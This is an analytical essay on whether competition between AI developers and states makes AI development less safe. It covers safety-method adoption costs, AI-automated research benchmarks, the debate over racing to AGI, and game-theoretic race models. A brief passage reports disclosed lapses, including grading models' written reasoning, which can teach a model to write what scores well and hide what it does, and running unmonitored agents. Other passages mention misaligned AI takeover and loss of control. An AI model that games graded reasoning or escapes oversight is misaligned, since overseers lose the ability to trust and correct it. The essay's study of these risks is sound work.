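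Because safety is a common good, the company in this example also undercounts the benefit. If an incident would do $100 billion of damage in total, the six-week version of the method would prevent $2 billion of expected harm for $300 million, and the company would still turn it down. Cheaper methods help because their price can fall below the most the company will pay, but they do not raise that limit, which is too low.

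The company's decision also depends on how likely it thinks an incident is. If it put the chance at 1 percent instead of 4, halving that chance would be worth only $25 million, and it would reject even the one-week version. Better tests can therefore change incentives by correcting the company's estimate. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described something similar there. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he counts strong biological safeguards among the measures that cost the company commercially. He says Anthropic has them because of concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biological tasks, and because of possible attempts at misuse. Amodei is defending his company's record, but his reasoning fits the example.

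### Methods that developers know but do not always use

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. In one, the company exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model rewarded for its reasoning can learn to write what scores well, which makes the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. In another, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Avoiding these two lapses required no scientific discovery. They may have come from haste or ordinary error. Better tools, such as software that won't start an agent unless a monitor is running, could prevent some errors.

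Developers can also withdraw a promise to wait. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, criticized the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous capabilities. He complained that it had dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Those commitments would have mattered most in the situation METR described, where the methods for ruling out misalignment fall short.

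Gaps in use limit what better technique can achieve. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", so that a 90 percent chance of success is one nine and 99 percent is two:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

In a simple model, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, makes the expected time before a permanent catastrophe ten times longer, so the returns to reliability don't diminish steeply. But suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent a year without a safety method and 1 percent with it, and that the developers responsible for a tenth of the risk skip the method. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 percent. If researchers add another nine, so that the method brings the chance down to 0.1 percent, the overall chance falls only to 1.09 percent. No further improvement to the method can bring it below 1 percent until the remaining developers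 use it.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a starting model with two improved versions. The first scores better on a safety measure but is no more capable in general. The second scores better on both safety and general capability, but it may be no safer overall, because a more capable model can also do more harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unintended gain in capability a capabilities externality.

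Hendrycks and Mazeika give training models on human preferences as one example. Researchers have presented this as a way to teach models human values, but users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences for summaries or computer code also makes models more capable. Work on truthfulness can have the same effect, since one way to make a model say fewer false things is to make it more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer work on honesty and on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

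Some AI safety researchers ask their colleagues to report a method's effect on general capability alongside its effect on safety, and to improve the balance between the two. In their data on image classifiers, more accurate models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection with almost no change in accuracy. Researchers can therefore check whether a safety method also increases general capability, at least where good measures of both exist.

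One objection is that safety researchers must advance capabilities because some problems appear only in advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered in 2022 that there were plenty of neglected problems to study, and that the rest of the field would build more capable systems anyway, which it clearly has. They also took seriously the worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and so leads to earlier launches.

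Their advice is in tension with the argument about the burden safety places on developers. Developers readily adopt a method that makes a product better, as they did with training on human preferences. If a method has no effect on capability, the only reason to adopt it is the harm it prevents. The safety methods that spread most easily are therefore often the ones that speed up the race. Researchers can partly avoid this by reducing the delay or computing power that a method requires. Even that can speed up releases, since a company that was already running a six-week test would launch five weeks sooner if the test took one week. If a company was skipping the test, the shorter version is almost entirely a gain.

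### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of this research themselves, which changes what an extra researcher or an extra dollar can achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects that included choosing training data and defending models against adversarial prompts. The model under test planned the experiments, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried them out on a single processor. Each run had 40 hours of processor time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard of comparison:

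Compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ time the model needed

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, a result that took an expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, doubled only about every 15 months and showed no acceleration.

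The tasks were deliberately easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had a score to work with, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component with no precedent in the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The best experts first checked how much their results varied from run to run, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

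Other evidence suggests that people are still better than models at choosing problems worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not test. Baig and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that researchers later published. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

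If AI can do much of the technical work, human effort may be worth more on institutions, but AI can also do some of the research on institutions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies in political economy than those a leading political scientist has published, though they mostly fail to pick better questions. The parts of institutional work that look hardest to automate are persuading a board, negotiating an agreement and earning the trust of people who might report a problem.

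The opposite conclusion follows for money. If an AI system can run a useful safety experiment for a few hundred dollars, technical research becomes a much better use of funds. A funder might then spend more on computing power for safety experiments while encouraging people to work on institutions, or on technical questions where results are hard to score. Those technical questions deserve particular attention because automation helps most where results are easy to check. If capabilities research is easier to check than safety research, AI will speed up capabilities research more.

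Automation also makes a company's internal decisions more important. Jaffe and Sherburn treat skill at designing experiments as a multiplier on computing power. Suppose a developer gives 95 units of computing power to capabilities and 5 to safety. Doubling the multiplier for both is equivalent to giving them 190 and 10 units, so safety's share is still one-twentieth. Moving 5 units from capabilities to safety would double that share to one-tenth. The decision to move them depends on leadership, incentives, and how much the company fears its rivals, and no technical result can settle it.

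Institutions may also have less time to act. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. The assessment is difficult for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At twice the earlier speed, capabilities would advance as much while a law took 18 months to pass as they previously did in three years. Anyone who expects that pace to continue has reason to favour changes that a company could make within weeks, such as giving its safety team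 a larger share of computing power.

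## The case that a race cannot or should not be prevented

Some people accept that competition makes AI more dangerous but see no point in trying to prevent a race to AGI, because they expect money, national rivalry and the number of capable developers to outweigh any norm against racing. Others think their own country or company should race because the world would be safer if it won. People often make both claims together, although if a race were unavoidable, there would be no need to urge a country to join it.

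### Is a race unavoidable?

In September 2026 industry insiders told Axios that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Mills, who reported this, adds that critics think the money at stake will always outweigh plans for oversight. The people named in the article hold other views. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that anyone can scale AI up safely and thinks that the staff who are scaling it up "are doing something wrong", which suggests he believes they have a choice. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the defence contractor Palantir, sees no conflict between the race and safety: "Human willpower is capable of figuring out how to safely scale these models."

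Large incentives discourage restraint but do not make it impossible. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while the company was preparing to go public. But a delay at one company does not prevent a race, and rivalry between states may be harder to restrain than rivalry between companies. RAND researchers modelled a state that weighs the advantage of being first against dangers such as uncontrolled AGI and war, and their results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

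The number of developers is a better argument that a race cannot be prevented. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. They warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer has an independent 2 percent chance of going ahead when all the others have stopped for safety's sake. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 10 percent with five developers (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 77 percent with 72 (1 − 0.98⁷²).

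Few of those 72 programmes could afford to train a frontier model, and developers do not decide independently, since a law or a frightening accident would affect many of them at once, so the relevant number is probably closer to five for now. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, on widely available hardware. It may then be impossible to stop a race that a handful of companies could call off today.

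### The racing view, and Washington's version of it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the racing view carefully before they attack it. In their definition, a country races if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before anyone else. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its competitors. Four assumptions support this policy:

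- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is already racing or soon will be.

American advocates see China as the rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In September 2026, as company heads called for pacing, President Trump said that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Earlier that year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

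Not everyone in the administration who talks about a race means a race to AGI, though. Transformer also quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, takes winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell China some H200 chips, which are highly capable AI processors. It would be unlikely to allow this if it expected AGI to determine who rules the world.

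A contest for market share never ends, so a country that comes second one year can try again the next. If Krishnan and Sacks are right about what is at stake, companies will still feel pressure to cut corners, but the United States has much less reason to risk catastrophe in order to win.

### Would a lead make the leader more careful?

Aschenbrenner's best argument for racing is that a lead could be used for safety. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he wrote, because the leader could spend part of it on alignment at the most dangerous moment and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei proposed a similar "entente strategy" in 2024, in which allied democracies would scale AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian states could share the benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a superior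 military. If somebody is certain to build AGI soon, it seems better for the more careful developer to build it first.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not start a preventive war, and would then either accept American terms or lose its government without unacceptable harm. They say he also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to make AI safer, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

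The best American models lead the best Chinese one by about three months, but Anthropic's closest rivals are other American companies. If Anthropic stopped for a month to work on alignment, it would lose ground to OpenAI and Google long before the United States lost its lead over China. The country could use its lead to develop AI more cautiously only if a law or an agreement made all its frontier developers slow down together. So even the most safety-minded version of the racing view depends on somebody changing the incentives of American companies.

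### Kreps's argument for speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps has a different reason to want faster development. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, she places the main danger in the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, writing that "uncertainty rather than capability drives miscalculation".

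She starts from what Robert Jervis called the security dilemma. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst and builds up its own forces. The rival sees this and does the same, until attacking early may look safer than waiting. AI makes the problem worse because states cannot count it the way they count missiles. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period of danger. AGI could then help leaders forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and governments with similar forecasts would be less likely to misread one another.

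Kreps makes this conditional on governments and competing companies being able to see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the code stays secret. She concedes that a state that shares this information may fall behind one that doesn't, and that leaders who trust a flawed model could escalate a crisis by mistake. So she is defending development that is fast and fairly open. A race discourages that openness, because anyone trying to win has a reason to hide good ideas.

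Her historical example is also less helpful than it looks. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. But all of these crises came after the first atomic bomb, so the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty. "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", Miles Brundage's chapter in the same collection, credits the later stability of the Cold War to slow work on strategic ideas, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries. Brundage fears that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, which would leave no time for a similar process.

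The two also expected AGI at very different times. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If AGI is only a year or two away, going faster can shorten the period of ambiguity by only a few months, and it leaves less time for testing. Kreps's case for letting rivals see one another's progress is stronger, and it does not require anyone to speed up.

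### Does racing pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest, regardless of how racing affects everyone else. They compare a country's payoffs in four situations. They change the numbers as their argument proceeds, but only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| Situation | Racing view | After counting the risks | After doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
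| The country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would still prefer that neither raced.

The payoff for both sides racing falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely. Misaligned AI might take over, a small group might seize power with AI that obeys it perfectly, or a frightened state might start a preventive war. Solving alignment removes only the first danger. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and public debate, which nobody can speed up at will.

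Supporters of racing argue that alignment researchers need highly capable models to study and to use as automated researchers, so slower AI progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is available for only half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it, so researchers get less done at every level of capability. A racing country could make up for this by giving safety research twice as much computing power, but competition with its rivals gives it a strong reason to spend that power on capabilities instead.

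The payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not dominate anyone. A one-generation lead might bring little military advantage, though a fifteen-generation lead might bring a great deal. Rivals can stay close by stealing a model, training their own on its outputs, or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Dan Wang, in a passage published by the Lowy Institute, also expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. James Fearon, who contributed to the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, argues that even a country with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power, because it could never rehearse a perfect first strike and the defender could use decoys or smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities.

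The strongest counterargument is that AI may soon speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a huge one. If research went ten times faster for the leader alone, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such an explosion would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would hold the advantage. This is a good reason not to want to win that way, but it is much less reassuring to a government that fears its rival will try anyway. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

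Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still does at least as well as holding back in every case. Against a restrained rival, both give 3, and against a racing rival, racing gives 1 instead of 0. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The argument depends on a claim that the table leaves out, that a country's own choice changes what its rival does.

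Let r be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and s the chance that it races if the country holds back. The expected payoffs in the last column are then:

Racing = 3(1 − r) + 1r = 3 − 2r

Holding back = 3(1 − s) + 0s = 3 − 3s

Holding back is better when s is less than two-thirds of r. If the rival is 90 percent likely to race against a racing country, restraint is better only if it brings that chance below 60 percent. With the racing view's original payoffs, restraint would have to bring it below about 27 percent. These thresholds are only illustrations. The two replies do not prove that restraint is best, but they make it worthwhile even when the rival is much less responsive to it.

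The answer changes if human extinction is worse than domination by a rival. The payoff when both race could then fall below 0, in which case a country should hold back even if its rival were certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but set it aside, and take no position on how to respond to such a rival.

### Can one country's restraint influence another?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on cooperation to make the rival less likely to race. They point out that the superpowers cooperated during the Cold War, and recommend agreements with inspections and penalties. They do not estimate how likely such cooperation is. Brundage is more specific about how inspectors might begin. Governments could track where specialised chips go, because frontier training needs large numbers of them and only a few companies can make the best ones.

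Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, give the best reason for doubt. They argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical. To check compliance, inspectors would need to see a state's military and economic secrets. Chip tracking partly avoids this problem, since a data centre is visible whatever its purpose, but tracking reveals little about what the chips are used for. Cooperation is therefore possible in principle, though none of this work shows that it is likely.

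Dan Hendrycks, who made much of the case for working on indirect factors, has joined Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in proposing that states deter one another from pursuing superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at it. Months earlier, Wang had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might gain time, but they worry that if sabotage stopped working, states would be left threatening to fire missiles at data centres.

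### Can talk of a race start one?

If a country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, false beliefs about the rival are dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as a race, and asked how people might describe it in ways that encourage collaboration. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh described how a race to AGI might emerge. AGI was still speculative, but at some point it might seem imminent, and leaders might believe that there could not be many winners. A government that believes its rival is racing will speed up, even if the belief is false. The rival sees this and then has a real reason to race.

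Companies have had reasons to encourage such beliefs. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official came to see the story as a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

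There is less evidence that this talk has changed what China does. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of America's new AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China, but that is one person's account. Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese responses each lead to more of the other, but there China is reacting to export restrictions more than to talk of a race. The two are difficult to separate, because Washington used that talk to justify the restrictions.

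### Is China racing to AGI?

Most later work on this question concludes that the Chinese government has not been racing. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also reports no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need to do. Rendall and colleagues reached the same conclusion in October 2026, though they limited it to what China says and does in public.

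These sources are less independent than they look. Much of the Transformer article relies on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues quote another of his works. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. The Hoover Institution (2026) disagrees with them and describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and one between the superpowers.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders on far less money. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* is probably still about right for the two governments, but its title gives too little weight to China's developers. A secret state programme or a change of policy in Beijing could prove it wrong, and American racing would make such a change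 more likely.

One of the two states most likely to race does not seem to be racing. This weakens the racing view's assumption that a rival state is already racing, and it counts against the claim that a race between states is unavoidable. It does not show that American companies could stop racing one another.

### What follows for research priorities

If a race is unavoidable, attempts to prevent it waste money and people's time, but the harm it does can still be reduced. Cheaper safety methods, hotlines between governments and protection for employees who report problems would all help. Hotlines and employee protection concern indirect factors, so technical research would not be the only work worth doing. States could also share what they learn about alignment. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear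 weapons, because it was safer if both sides had them. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so rivals could keep sharing such information while they competed.

If racing is desirable because it is safer for a cautious developer to lead, campaigns to slow that developer do harm. The priorities would be to protect its models from theft and to make sure it uses its lead to improve safety. If Kreps is right, researchers should work on tests and disclosures that let rivals judge one another's progress.

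If a race between states can and should be prevented, accurate research on what China is doing is especially valuable, because a mistake about that could start the race. Few people can be certain either way. Someone who is 80 percent sure that a race is unavoidable should still value work on prevention at a fifth of what it would be worth if they were sure the race was avoidable. If the race risks human extinction, that may be enough to justify the work.

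## Does competition make AI development less safe?

The case against racing depends on the claim that a race makes catastrophe more likely. Support for that claim comes mostly from mathematical models, along with one online experiment and scattered reports about particular launches. In most models, developers who compete for a prize but share the damage from a disaster take more risk than they would if they decided together. The results differ on whether extra rivals make things worse and whether rivals should be able to see one another's progress.

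### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model that economists still cite. It uses five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. It can be anything between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- µ is the importance of skill. When µ is low, a team gains a lot by cutting corners.
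- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

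Suppose there are two such hostile teams (µ = 1), and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the team gains about 0.01. It also adds a 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to lower its safety, and the other team has the same reason.

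As both teams cut safety further, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's project is more likely to fail. At s = 0.5, a team gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from the next small cut and loses 0.005, so both stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, although both teams could have kept s at 1 and had the same even chance of winning.

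The general rule depends on what the teams know. In each case safety cannot go above 1:

Nobody knows any capability: s = µ / (en)

Each team knows only its own: s = c / (en − e + 1)

Everyone knows everything: s = Δ / e for the leading team, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
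|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at e = 0.5 and the importance of skill at µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

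Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to take just enough risk that the second team stops trying to catch up. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety. This supports one part of the racing view, that a large lead leaves room for caution, but it also means that the closest races are the most dangerous.

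In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, the first AI determines the whole outcome, and no customer or court punishes a careless team. These assumptions nearly guarantee some corner-cutting, so the model is more useful for working out what makes corner-cutting worse than for showing that it happens.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

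They also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only when there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

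A stripped-down calculation shows how this can happen. It is simpler than the economists' own model, because it treats the chance of doom as fixed when in their model it depends on how firms divide their resources. Let N be the number of equally matched firms, V the value of winning, L the loss from doom, d the chance of doom if a firm races, and d′ the chance if that firm quits and the others carry on:

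Racing = (1 − d)V/N − dL

Quitting = −d′L

Suppose winning the race is worth V = 100, a disaster would cause each firm a loss of L = 100, and the chance of disaster is d = 30 percent. With two firms equally likely to win, each expects 35 − 30 = 5 from the race. With three, each expects about 23 − 30 = −7, so all three would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm quits and the risk stays at 30 percent, that firm expects −30, so it is better off staying in.

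Making doom ten times worse does not change this choice. With L = 1,000, racing gives about −277 and quitting gives −300, so racing is still better by about 23. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model of when to deploy AGI. In that model, the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so its size does not deter anyone.

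The result depends on d′, the chance of doom if one firm quits. If one firm's exit cut the chance of doom from 30 to 5 percent, then with L = 100 a firm among three would expect −5 from quitting and −7 from racing, so it would quit. A company that says its own restraint would change nothing is claiming that d′ is no lower than the chance of doom if it stays in the race. That claim is more believable from the sixth-best developer than from the leader.

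In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI forward. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can also lower the chance of doom once AGI arrives, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capability. Above that number, extra resources raise the chance. A limit on computing power could therefore make doom more likely once AGI arrives if the industry is concentrated. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, since that depends on how much companies think AGI is worth and how likely they think doom is.

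### Whether more rivals make it worse

An earlier paper by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), found instead that having two rivals can be the worst case, and that adding more rivals makes each one less reckless.

In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses x, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. Looser players are more likely to win, and each player's chance of winning is its own xᵅ divided by the sum of all players' xᵅ. The exponent α measures how decisive a technical advantage is. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest player's choice. Each player's payoff is −1 for catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning.

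A player who is more careful than the others therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium everyone matches the most reckless player. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind by setting fire to the ocean. Compton's π was then 0, though he later agreed to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million. If he had been competing against several less scrupulous rivals, his caution would not have changed the outcome.

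The players can settle on a shared level of x only if:

α × (N − 1)π / [N(N + π)] ≤ survival elasticity

Survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by 1 percent. The left-hand side is the temptation to loosen restrictions slightly more than the other players do. With α = 1 and a small prize (π = 0.1), the temptation is 0.024 for two players and 0.016 for five, because a small edge is less likely to decide the winner among more players.

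But with π = 10, the temptation rises from 0.42 for two players to 0.53 for five. According to the formula, three players are more tempted than two when π is above 1. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than coming second has a π well below 1. Shareholders who think only about money may not, because a catastrophe can cost them no more than their stake, and losing the race might cost them much of it anyway. So whether extra competitors make development more dangerous depends partly on how bad the people in charge think losing the race would be compared with a catastrophe.

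Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one rule set the same research effort for all three, to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 percent. Requiring every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, without slowing the race in any other way, lowers the chance only to 53.6 percent. Most of the reduction in risk in this model therefore comes from taking more time.

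Gan attributes the speed to two causes. Each company bears only part of the harm it might do, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

These figures follow from an assumed scenario and are poor evidence of whether that scenario is right. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other forces do not. If the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies behave as assumed.

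In Gan's model, each company becomes more willing to trade safety for speed as the number of companies grows, which agrees with the result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Ideal open source, in which every company publishes its findings immediately, has the opposite effect. No company could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases come late and leave much out, but the ideal case is still a reason to doubt that close followers always make a race worse.

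### When rivals hold back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, took these remarks as the starting point for a model of two firms.

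When risk is low compared with the profit from better technology, each firm in the model keeps going whatever its rival does, but when risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops. The same race can therefore begin as a prisoner's dilemma and later become a problem of trust. If both firms can see each other stop, and both know that the other is rational, they stop by a definite date. If they learn of each other's stops too slowly, they may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. Very low trust has the same result, because each firm suspects that its rival would keep going.

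In September, after the public calls for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) returned to the question in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, firms can pause and restart while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, the firms may race or pace. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though the firms care only about their own profits.

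How high the danger has to be is less reassuring. Starting from the point where capability and safety are level, two firms do better by pacing together than by racing only if:

Risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profit when both race

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full racing speed, and the risk is an average that accounts for the danger growing as the firms race. If profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, and g is one half, pacing would pay only if racing carried a risk of at least 5 percent a year. Two profit-seeking firms could therefore accept a 4 percent annual chance of destroying their industry, and perhaps everyone else, without either making a mistake.

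*Cooperating against Catastrophe* contradicts the argument that a shared catastrophe does not affect anyone's decision. In the paper, a leader's pause directly lowers the danger, and the rival can see the pause and respond, whereas in the simplified three-firm race, quitting changed nothing. How much one developer's restraint reduces the total risk is an empirical question, and probably depends on the size of its lead.

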